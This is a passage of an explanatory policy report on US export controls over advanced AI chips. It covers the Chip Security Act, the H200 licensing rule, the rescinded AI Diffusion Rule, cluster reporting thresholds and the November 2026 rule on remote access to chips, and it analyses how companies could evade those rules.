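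Some supporters also have commercial interests. GeoComply, whose joint paper with ASF praises Congress for taking up location verification, would gain customers if the law required it. Its description of the problem is still accurate, since smugglers commonly declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and rely on the exporter having no way to check.

### The defense bill

The sponsors' best chance of passing the act was to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The manager's amendment to the Senate version would include it, according to a news report of July 15, 2026 (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). The Match Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, on chip exports to China, would be attached along with it.

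In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) described all three measures as already part of the Senate's version. On November 23, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) still called the export ban a proposed amendment and noted that the House had passed its defense bill without comparable provisions. The administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

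On December 3, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. Eastland reported the next day, citing people familiar with the talks, that the three bills had gone through with minimal changes and that leaders might release the final package within days. The White House usually lobbies for last-minute changes at this stage. A year earlier, with White House support, Nvidia got another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense bill. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed the package, and the Chip Security Act was not law.

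## Licensing the export of AI chips

The Chip Security Act deals with chips that have already left the United States. Many shipments also need an export license before they leave, and since 2022 the government has repeatedly changed which chips and buyers require a license and how likely it is to grant one.

### From application to decision

Whether an AI chip needs a license depends mainly on its performance, its destination and where the receiving company has its headquarters.

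The 2023 rule put a data-center chip in the strictest class if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100 easily meets both tests. Its area is 814 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 19.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters needed a license to send such chips to about 40 countries before November 2026, and now need one for about 45. They also need one for any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, wherever the chips are going.

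The exporter applies to BIS, naming the product, the quantity, the parties and the intended use. BIS consults other agencies, normally the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, before it approves or refuses. The agencies start from one of three review policies:

- Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to.
- Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts without leaning either way at the start.
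- Under a presumption of approval, they agree unless they find a problem.

These review policies affect who applies, though none guarantees an outcome. When BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most favorable terms of the countries on the list. Most shipments of AI chips there need a license, but applications have a presumption of approval. In July 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the US government approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips in the UAE without a license. In the same announcement, the UAE reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in US data centers.

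### Why the test changed in 2023

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a license for China only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the performance measure that preceded TPP and had links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's H800 was an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Its performance was more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a license because its links were below the speed limit.

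The October 2023 rule removed link speed as a criterion, which put the H800 in the strictest class. To stay out of that class, designers now had to reduce a chip's computing performance, as Nvidia did with the H20. The H20 had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9. This also kept it out of the lighter class of controls, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a performance density of 3.2 for slower chips.

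But the H20 could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3,350. Memory speed matters a lot for running a finished model, because the chip has to read the weights repeatedly as it produces text. The H20 could therefore serve a chatbot well despite having only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 after all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

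### The AI Diffusion Rule

Under the 2023 rule, exporters could still send AI chips to much of the world without a license. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for AI Diffusion, which required a license for exports to every country, with exceptions. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) describes the aim as keeping large clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

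The rule sorted the world into three tiers, whose sizes Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) gives:

| Tier | Destinations | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19, counting the United States and allies such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan | Generally unrestricted |
| Second | All other countries, including Malaysia, India and Poland | License required, with approval up to a national cap |
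| Third | 25, including China and Russia | Effectively prohibited |

The cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count toward it. Under a license exception, each recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

Companies that wanted more could apply for approval as data center operators, which required them to meet security conditions. Companies with headquarters in the first tier could apply for universal approval, which let them build in most of the world without a license for each shipment. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Second-tier companies could apply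 for national approval, one country at a time. Each approval had its own cap, which rose to about 5.06 billion TPP, or 320,000 H100s, by the end of 2027.

Under these rules, the data center near Kuala Lumpur could have bought 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) as a small order. An order for 10,000 would have used a fifth of Malaysia's three-year cap. The data center would have needed national approval to buy 60,000.

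The small-order exception was the easiest part to abuse. Six front companies could have bought 1,700 H100s each in a year without applying for a license, giving them more than 10,000 in total, enough for the training run in the first section. But a lower limit would have required more universities and ordinary businesses to apply for licenses.

Many second-tier countries objected to their placement. The European Commission complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries, and only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push buyers toward Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule had signaled to 120 nations that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States for AI. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports all three objections.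 Smith's is the strongest because data centers take years to plan and their owners need to know that chips will be available. Chinese suppliers were a weaker threat in the short run because Huawei was making so few chips.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. A draft replacement in early 2026 set export conditions by the size of the installation. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to accept inspections by US officials, and those with 200,000 or more chips would have had to invest in US data centers and obtain security assurances from their governments. The Commerce Department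 withdrew the draft in March 2026.

The Diffusion Rule therefore remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. BIS formally rescinded it through a new rule, effective November 19, 2026, that mainly restricts remote access to chips. The new rule removed the tiers, the small-order exception and the special approvals for data centers, but The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it kept the worldwide reach of US law over advanced chips made abroad. The new rule also added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries.

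### The H200 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China would be able to buy Nvidia's H200. The rule implementing this took effect on January 15, 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s). AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory speed of 8,000 GB/s. The full H100 is within both limits, though in 2023 BIS blocked even the weakened version made for China.

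The applicant has to meet a long list of further conditions:

- *US supply.* The exports must not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that US users need.
- *Volume.* China and Macau together may receive no more than half as much of a product, measured by TPP, as US customers have received since it went on sale.
- *Use.* The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and no prohibited party may take part in the deal or get remote access.
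- *Customer checks.* The applicant must submit a description of the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers.
- *Remote users.* It must list any intended remote users located in, or with a parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
- *Rented chips.* A buyer that rents out the chips must not give prohibited parties access to algorithms trained on them, nor pass trained weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
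- *Physical security.* The applicant must describe how the buyer protects the site.
- *Specifications.* It must report the chip's main performance figures, explain any changes since launch and say how many units it has shipped in the United States.
- *Testing.* An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves.

The volume condition limits shipments to China to half of those to US customers. This makes it hard to export another chip like the H20, which was designed only for China, because a chip with no US sales would have a cap of zero. For the H200 the cap may be loose. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers since launch, it could send 500,000 to China, even if those customers had since moved on to newer chips.

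The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It may test a sample if it chooses the sample itself. BIS announced that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the specifications named in the rule cover only the chip's speed, memory and links. The tests could catch an exporter who shipped faster chips labeled as H200s, but they can't show what a buyer will do with genuine H200s.

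To check that buyers do not misuse the chips, BIS depends on information that the buyer gives the exporter. BIS says it will routinely confirm that the certifications are accurate, but its inspectors need the host government's help, and the Chinese government commands the military that the rule is meant to keep from getting the chips. Buyers' promises not to misuse the chips are therefore the weakest part of the rule. The volume cap and the laboratory tests are easier to enforce because the evidence is in the United States.

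Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported to China from the United States, while those exported from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. Factories in Taiwan make the H200, so the chips have to pass through the United States to qualify for this review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) points out that a US tariff with the same performance thresholds came in alongside the rule. The government collects this 25 percent tariff when the chips arrive in the United States.

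### What Nvidia sold

In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China, about 2 percent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this generation includes chips other than the H200 and that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

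The Chinese government turned out to be a bigger obstacle to H200 exports than BIS. It restricted imports of the chip to encourage companies to use domestic ones, and around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

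On November 17, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. It did not say why or for how long. The announcement came a day after BIS released its rule on remote access, at a time when the company's ties to China were under political scrutiny. As of early December, the January rule was still in force, so Nvidia or another company could still apply for licenses.

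### Chinese companies outside China

The license requirement for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country dates from November 2023. The Diffusion Rule moved part of this requirement into its new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, BIS answered that the older requirement was still in effect.

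Suppose the company in Shanghai sets up a subsidiary near Kuala Lumpur, and the subsidiary orders 1,000 H100s from a US distributor in June 2026. BIS was not then enforcing a license requirement for Malaysia as a destination. But the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai, so the distributor needs a license and faces a presumption of denial.

The H200 rule eases review only for users located in China or Macau. The parent could get case-by-case review for H200s delivered to Shanghai, where US officials have the least access, while its Malaysian subsidiary would face a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS gave no reason for the difference.

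If the subsidiary had bought its H100s a year earlier, it could probably keep running them. The guidance says that bona fide data center operators who otherwise follow the rules do not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". This relief does not cover new sales, and the guidance refers companies to the procedure for disclosing their own violations.

The test is harder to apply when the parent is unclear. If the Shanghai company owned 40 percent of a Malaysian business and a Malaysian group owned the rest, the ultimate parent might be Malaysian. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets a note in the November 2026 rule as requiring exporters to consider control as well as ownership. BIS said in the same rule that the test had always covered purchases made on behalf of a company from a restricted country, and data centers where such a company uses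 more than half of the computing power. A front company that conceals its real parent would still pass unless the exporter's checks revealed that parent.

### The AI Overwatch Act

BIS can reverse its licensing policy at any time, as it did for the H200. The AI Overwatch Act would make such reversals harder. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025, after Trump's H200 announcement, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January by 42 to 2.

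One of the bill's two main parts would ban sales of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to Eastland's description of the version negotiated for the annual defense bill. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes such sales, so the ban would mainly stop him from later allowing them, for instance as part of a trade deal.

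The other part of the bill, as introduced in the House, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain individual licenses. Congress could then block a license by enacting a joint resolution, Kasanmascheff explains. Mast modeled this on the review of large foreign arms sales.

Judging by arms sales, Congress would probably rarely block a license. A president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. The notices might matter more for their publicity, since a company would know that Congress would see the deal before it closed.

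Under the bill as introduced, Congress could try to stop a license but could not grant one. This answers part of the criticism from the right. The activist Laura Loomer, quoted in Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026), warned that the bill would give Congress a veto and that a Democratic speaker might "greenlight sales" to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, endorsed a complaint that the bill would limit the president's authority. Mast intended the bill to do that, and it would, particularly through its ban on Blackwell-class chips.

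Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove the provisions, according to a Politico report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, but negotiators kept the bill in the defense package. Of two related bills, the Gain AI Act would have given US buyers first claim on chips before companies could sell them to China, and the SAFE Chips Act would have extended the existing restrictions for more than two years.

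### Easier licenses for chips with security features

Licensing could also depend on a chip's security features. CNAS has suggested exempting chips with approved security features from new restrictions. BIS could adopt this idea by reviewing license applications for these chips under a more favorable policy, or by creating a license exception so that exporters would not have to apply.

The chip security feature that would justify easier license terms depends on the destination. In Malaysia, the main worry is resale to China, so a chip that regularly proves its location removes much of the reason for refusing a license. Proof of location is almost useless for a sale to China itself, so BIS would need a feature that limits how the chip can be used. One example is a "fixed set", which restricts the other chips it can connect to at high speed. This hampers large training runs but not the running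 of chatbots.

China probably would not accept such chips. It has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, and it has been turning away H200s even though they have no known limits of this kind. The idea therefore has better prospects in countries such as Malaysia.

BIS would also have to consider what happens if someone breaks the feature after a million chips have gone abroad. It could stop further sales, but it could control the chips already sold only if they required an operating license and the licensing mechanism had survived the attack. A cautious BIS might start with small quotas and raise them as evidence of security accumulated.

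The H200 rule already attaches conditions to access, but none requires a security feature on the chip. Approvals for exports to the UAE likewise came with a wider agreement on AI cooperation and investment. So far, the government has relied on certifications and political commitments when easing controls.

### Selling or refusing

The administration argues for selling chips to China on the grounds that Chinese developers who build on American chips will stay dependent on them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia and AMD add that broad restrictions shut US companies out of a large market and push China to develop its own chips faster.

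The best evidence for this view is that the Chinese government restricts H200 imports, which it would have little reason to do if the imports did nothing to hold back Chinese chipmakers. But these restrictions also make the strategy hard to carry out, because Chinese companies can't become dependent on chips that their government won't let in.

The commercial argument is weaker for now. Licensed sales to China brought in only about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and the company says demand for its newest chips exceeds supply. If supply caught up with demand, losing sales to China would hurt Nvidia more and might leave it with less to spend on research.

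Opponents of the sales argue that the chips would help China's military and its AI developers. Mast said the issue was "the future of military warfare", and Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to The Business Times' *US House panel advances bill to give Congress authority*. The comparison is strained, since most buyers of AI chips use them for ordinary business. But a license can't easily restrict the chips to such uses once they are in China.

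Comparing total computing power gives the opponents a better argument. In 16-bit calculations, an H200 is about two-fifths as fast as Nvidia's B300, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong equal roughly 240,000 B300s. Releasing them would give Chinese companies more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output, which the Institute for Progress expected to equal 160,000 B300s at most.

Chinese companies also appear to want the chips badly. When BIS restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study of leading Chinese open models that found numerical patterns suggesting developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. If the study is right, those developers value the chips highly, and refusing a license does not always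 stop them from using the chips.

The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Over the next year or two, large H200 sales would almost certainly add to China's computing power, because Huawei can't yet supply the same amount itself. Supporters of the sales say they would keep China's industry dependent on American chips, but that benefit would take longer to appear, and Beijing is already working to prevent it.

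## Licensing computing clusters and rented computing power

The export licenses in the previous section control who may receive a chip. Muehlhauser also wanted the government to control large collections of chips, whoever owned them. People use "cluster licensing" for several duties that give the government very different amounts of power:

- *Cluster reporting.* The owner of a large cluster has to tell the government where it is and how powerful it is, but doesn't need permission for it.
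- *A cluster license.* The owner needs permission to build the cluster or to run it.
- *A supply license.* The owner may build and run the cluster, but needs permission to provide its computing power to certain users.

At the start of December 2026, the only licenses US federal law required for computing clusters or rented computing power were for supplying data centers abroad. A 2023 executive order had introduced a requirement to report computing clusters, but the next administration ended it.

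No country appears to require a license for a computing cluster because of the AI models it could train. Governments limit data centers for other reasons. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and since 2022 it has made companies compete for small amounts of new capacity. Malaysia approves projects one by one, and American builders need local permits for construction, power and emissions. A data center full of H100s could get the same permits as one full of video-streaming servers that draws the same power.

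A cluster license aimed at AI would also need conditions on how the owner uses the cluster. The owner might have to keep records of large training runs, check its customers, or install the power switch that Muehlhauser suggested.

The US government has come closest to licensing clusters through its export controls. The draft chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 set stricter conditions for larger installations. A foreign company with no other source of advanced chips would have needed US permission to build a large cluster, and US inspectors could have visited it. An American company could have built the same cluster in the United States without that permission or those inspections. The draft therefore served Matheny's aim of keeping computing power from hostile users better than Muehlhauser's aim of knowing about every dangerous cluster.

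### The 2023 reporting thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, as Matheny had suggested, to make companies report large training runs and clusters. The threshold for a training run was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the model learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Owners had to report a cluster if its machines were in one data center, were connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second.

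The main thresholds for runs and clusters fitted together. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster just above its threshold could do 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ / (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

But the order counted operations without regard to their bit length. A cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the threshold in 16-bit operations and only about 50,500 in 8-bit operations, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued that the cluster was above or below it. A threshold in TPP would have avoided this problem.

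The restriction to one data center was a bigger weakness. A company could have put 40,000 H100s at each of three sites and reported none of them, even if it used all three to train one model. OpenAI used several data centers to train GPT-4.5.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finished the rule. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations but puts duties on developers, not on owners of clusters.

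In January 2024, the Commerce Department had also proposed know-your-customer rules that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers, and the reports on AI training came from Biden's order. The department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and the revocation of his order removed the basis for the AI reports.

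### Renting chips before November 2026

BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China, and data centers there sold computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but renting gave Chinese developers an apparently legal alternative.

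In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers about data centers that rent out computing power to train AI models for companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Suppliers were to treat such training as a warning sign that the models might have military-intelligence uses or help with weapons of mass destruction. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that a foreign company that trained such a model could be added to the Entity List. The policy did not prohibit ordinary commercial training.

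BIS now says some of these rentals were already illegal when they took place, because its 2023 license requirement for companies based in restricted countries covered data centers where such a company used more than half of the computing power. BIS encouraged companies that had violated the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past projects "significant but contestable", and the *Toaster* article treats them as a retroactive ban.

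That criticism seems fair in the case of a data center that relied on the old advice. BIS has a better case against a company that ordered thousands of chips solely for one Chinese tenant, because that is close to buying them on the tenant's behalf.

### The supply license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier of advanced AI chips or servers now needs a license if it knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for companies based in restricted countries. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there.

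Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of the chips. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

TechCrunch rounded this to about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). For Nvidia's B200, the number is about 333.

The limit applies to computing power from a single data center or from "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that sites are linked if their networks let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. This closes the gap in Biden's order, since a company can no longer stay below the limit just by spreading a connected cluster over several buildings.

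The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. BIS treats the start of a prohibited rental as a change of end use, and therefore as an in-country transfer. If the data center near Kuala Lumpur has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to the company in Shanghai, the total is 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the Shanghai company asks for 800 instead, the total rises to 12.6 million, and the data center needs a license before it can agree, even though no chips move. The data center needs this license even if it bought the chips secondhand and had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships chips without needing a license must tell the recipient about this license requirement.

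The older requirement still applies alongside the new limit. If a data center bought 1,000 H100s to rent 600 to the Shanghai company, the rented chips would total about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new limit, but the company would be using more than half of the computing power. If the data center bought 10,000 H100s and rented 2,000 to the company, only the new limit would be a problem.

BIS will review applications for supply licenses case by case, but it would presume denial if the Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary tried to buy the same H100s. Treating renting more leniently makes some sense because a data center can cut off a tenant more easily than anyone can take back a chip. But Legal 500 notes that BIS has not explained what would persuade it to approve an application.

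#### Customer checks

Suppliers have to find out how a foreign data center screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Otherwise BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a prohibited use.

Even without that presumption, ignorance is a weak defense. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier that receives an implausible answer therefore can't ignore it and ship the chips.

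The checks go further than the identity checks proposed for American cloud companies in 2024. A data center may need to know what its customers do with the computing power and whom they do it for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many existing contracts don't give data centers the right to this information. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends adding terms that ban prohibited uses and resale and that let the data center audit, suspend or drop a customer.

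#### The 90-day transition

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to companies from restricted countries have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue. The deadline is February 17, 2027, and applying by then is not enough.

The rule does not specify what happens to a data center whose application is still pending on that day, mentioning only "future export restrictions". It also does not define "significant" for this purpose, though WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS meant the 12 million TPP limit. Public comments close on January 19, less than a month before the deadline, which leaves BIS little time to clear up these questions.

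#### Recommender systems

A data center can exceed the limit without a license if it provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such a system ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, as a shopping site or video app does. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security.

The system must be designed and used only for this purpose, and it must not generate new content. A video app could rent 5,000 H100s to choose which clips to show, but not if the system also wrote captions for them. Even a meter on the chips could not show which job the chips were doing, so BIS depends on reports from the supplier and the data center.

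Katten also found a contradiction in the published rule. The regulation exempts recommender systems, but the introduction says that data centers serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. A company that wants to rely on the exemption should probably ask BIS first.

#### Five new countries

Separately from the limit on renting, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS reviews these applications case by case and considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with US officials. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

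Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this license, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), the reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. They would help BIS learn about American-owned clusters in the five countries over time. But they cover shipments, not what a site still holds, and BIS gets no equivalent reports on clusters in the United States.

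The exemption covers only the license for sending chips to these countries. An American cloud company that rents 2,000 H100s in its Malaysian data center to the company in Shanghai still needs a supply license. The same rule applies to the companies that the United States has approved to receive chips in the UAE.

### What 750 chips can train

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. At the same efficiency, 750 H100s would need

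2,790,000 / 750 = 3,720 hours, or 155 days

A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips at one site, without a supply license, to repeat that run in about five months. The table compares the limit with other thresholds, some of which only required a report.

| Threshold | Amount | In H100s | Days to repeat V3's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | About 750 | 155 |
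| Matheny's proposal for cluster reporting | 1,000 AI chips | 1,000 | 116 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 | 68 |
| Draft of early 2026, quick approval | 1,000 GB300s | About 2,500 | 46 |
| 2023 executive order, cluster reporting | 10²⁰ operations per second | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1 to 2 |

The GB300 figure counts each unit as a single B300 and compares 16-bit speeds.

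In 16-bit arithmetic, Biden's threshold comes to 1.6 billion TPP, or 133 times the November limit. The November limit can be much lower, even though exceeding it requires permission rather than just a form, because it applies only to customers whom the United States already refuses to sell chips to. Biden's threshold applied to every large cluster in the country, most of them harmless.

A limit of 750 H100s stops a developer from renting a cluster for frontier training, because a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years at 40 percent of peak speed. It does much less to stop smaller projects, such as fine-tuning an existing model or testing new training methods. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer using the methods of December 2026 could match V3, released two years earlier, in about 17 days on 750 H100s.

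Because the limit is set in TPP, it does not loosen as chips get faster. A developer can rent 333 B200s or 760 H100s and have the same computing power. Under a limit of 1,000 chips, a developer could more than double its computing power by switching from H100s to B200s. Neither kind of limit adjusts for better algorithms, so BIS would have to lower the limit from time to time.

### Split orders, hidden owners and models made to order

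Suppose the company in Shanghai wants 10,500 H100s. It rents 700 from each of 15 providers in different countries, whose data centers are not connected to one another. Each provider supplies about 11 million TPP, so none needs a supply license.

The company could try to connect the sites itself with software that pools the corrections between them. BIS might then argue that the data centers were linked, but the license requirement would apply only if a supplier or provider knew about the link. A provider sees its own customer using 700 chips and sending data out, and has no duty to compare customer lists with competitors.

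Splitting its order probably sets the company back a lot on a frontier training run, because the links between the sites are slow, but it makes almost no difference for serving a chatbot or running many separate experiments. The limit is therefore much easier to evade for running models than for training the biggest ones, although BIS wants to restrict both. If BIS found out about such an arrangement, it could write to the companies involved to say that they needed a license for further shipments.

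The limit is also unclear when one data center has many small Chinese customers. If 20 unrelated start-ups each rent 50 H100s, the total is 15.8 million TPP. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule is unclear on whether to add such customers' computing power together. BIS should settle this soon, because the answer determines how many customers a data center has to investigate. The data center can concentrate on the few that rent hundreds of chips if the limit applies to each customer group separately, but it might also have to check who owns a start-up with eight H100s if the limit applies to all of them together.

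The rule is harder to enforce when a customer hides its owner. The Shanghai company could set up a business in Singapore, with a local director who claims to own it, and have that business rent 5,000 H100s. The presumption of knowledge applies to a data center that won't answer questions, but this data center would answer them all, though with false information about the owner. It would have knowingly broken the rule only if it was highly probable that the Shanghai company owned the customer. Warning signs might include a new company with no products renting thousands of chips, or payments from someone other than the customer, but a careful front company would avoid both.

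The rule deals more directly with models made to order. Suppose an independent Singaporean company rents 2,000 H100s, trains a model for the company in Shanghai and hands over the model. The Shanghai company never uses the chips, even remotely. BIS still treats this as indirect access, so the data center's supplier needs a license if it knows about the arrangement. The same applies if the Singaporean company only takes part in the training, or provides a model to the Shanghai company.

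The word "providing" is very broad. A European company might train a general-purpose model on rented chips, sell access to thousands of customers and find that one of them is a subsidiary of a Chinese bank. Read literally, the rule could make that sale a concern for the data center and its chip supplier. BIS could reasonably limit the rule to models built for restricted companies, or to sales above some size, but a narrower definition would also make it easy for the Singaporean company to excuse its sale by calling the model a general product, even if it sold it to only one customer.

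The remote-access rule in section 744.24 does not cover chips that stay in the United States. If a company in Shanghai rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia, nobody exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so the rule does not apply, though other controls might, such as those on support for military intelligence. This gap is less serious in practice than a similar gap in Malaysia would be, because US authorities can demand records from a company in Virginia and order it to stop. But they first need a reason to investigate, and the customer checks proposed in 2024 might have given them one.

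### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS may not have had the authority to issue the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale reads the new rule as an attempt to regulate a service as well, including when one foreign company provides it to another on chips that stay where they are.

BIS can reply that it is still controlling items, since a chip's end use changes when a restricted company starts to rent it. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". But BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 law to remote access through cloud services. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials thought they needed a new law. A company might struggle to get a court ruling on the question, because the 2018 law exempts BIS from most of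 the usual court review of agency rules.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026). The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate never took it up. By early December 2026 the bill had not become law, and it was not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the defense bill. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

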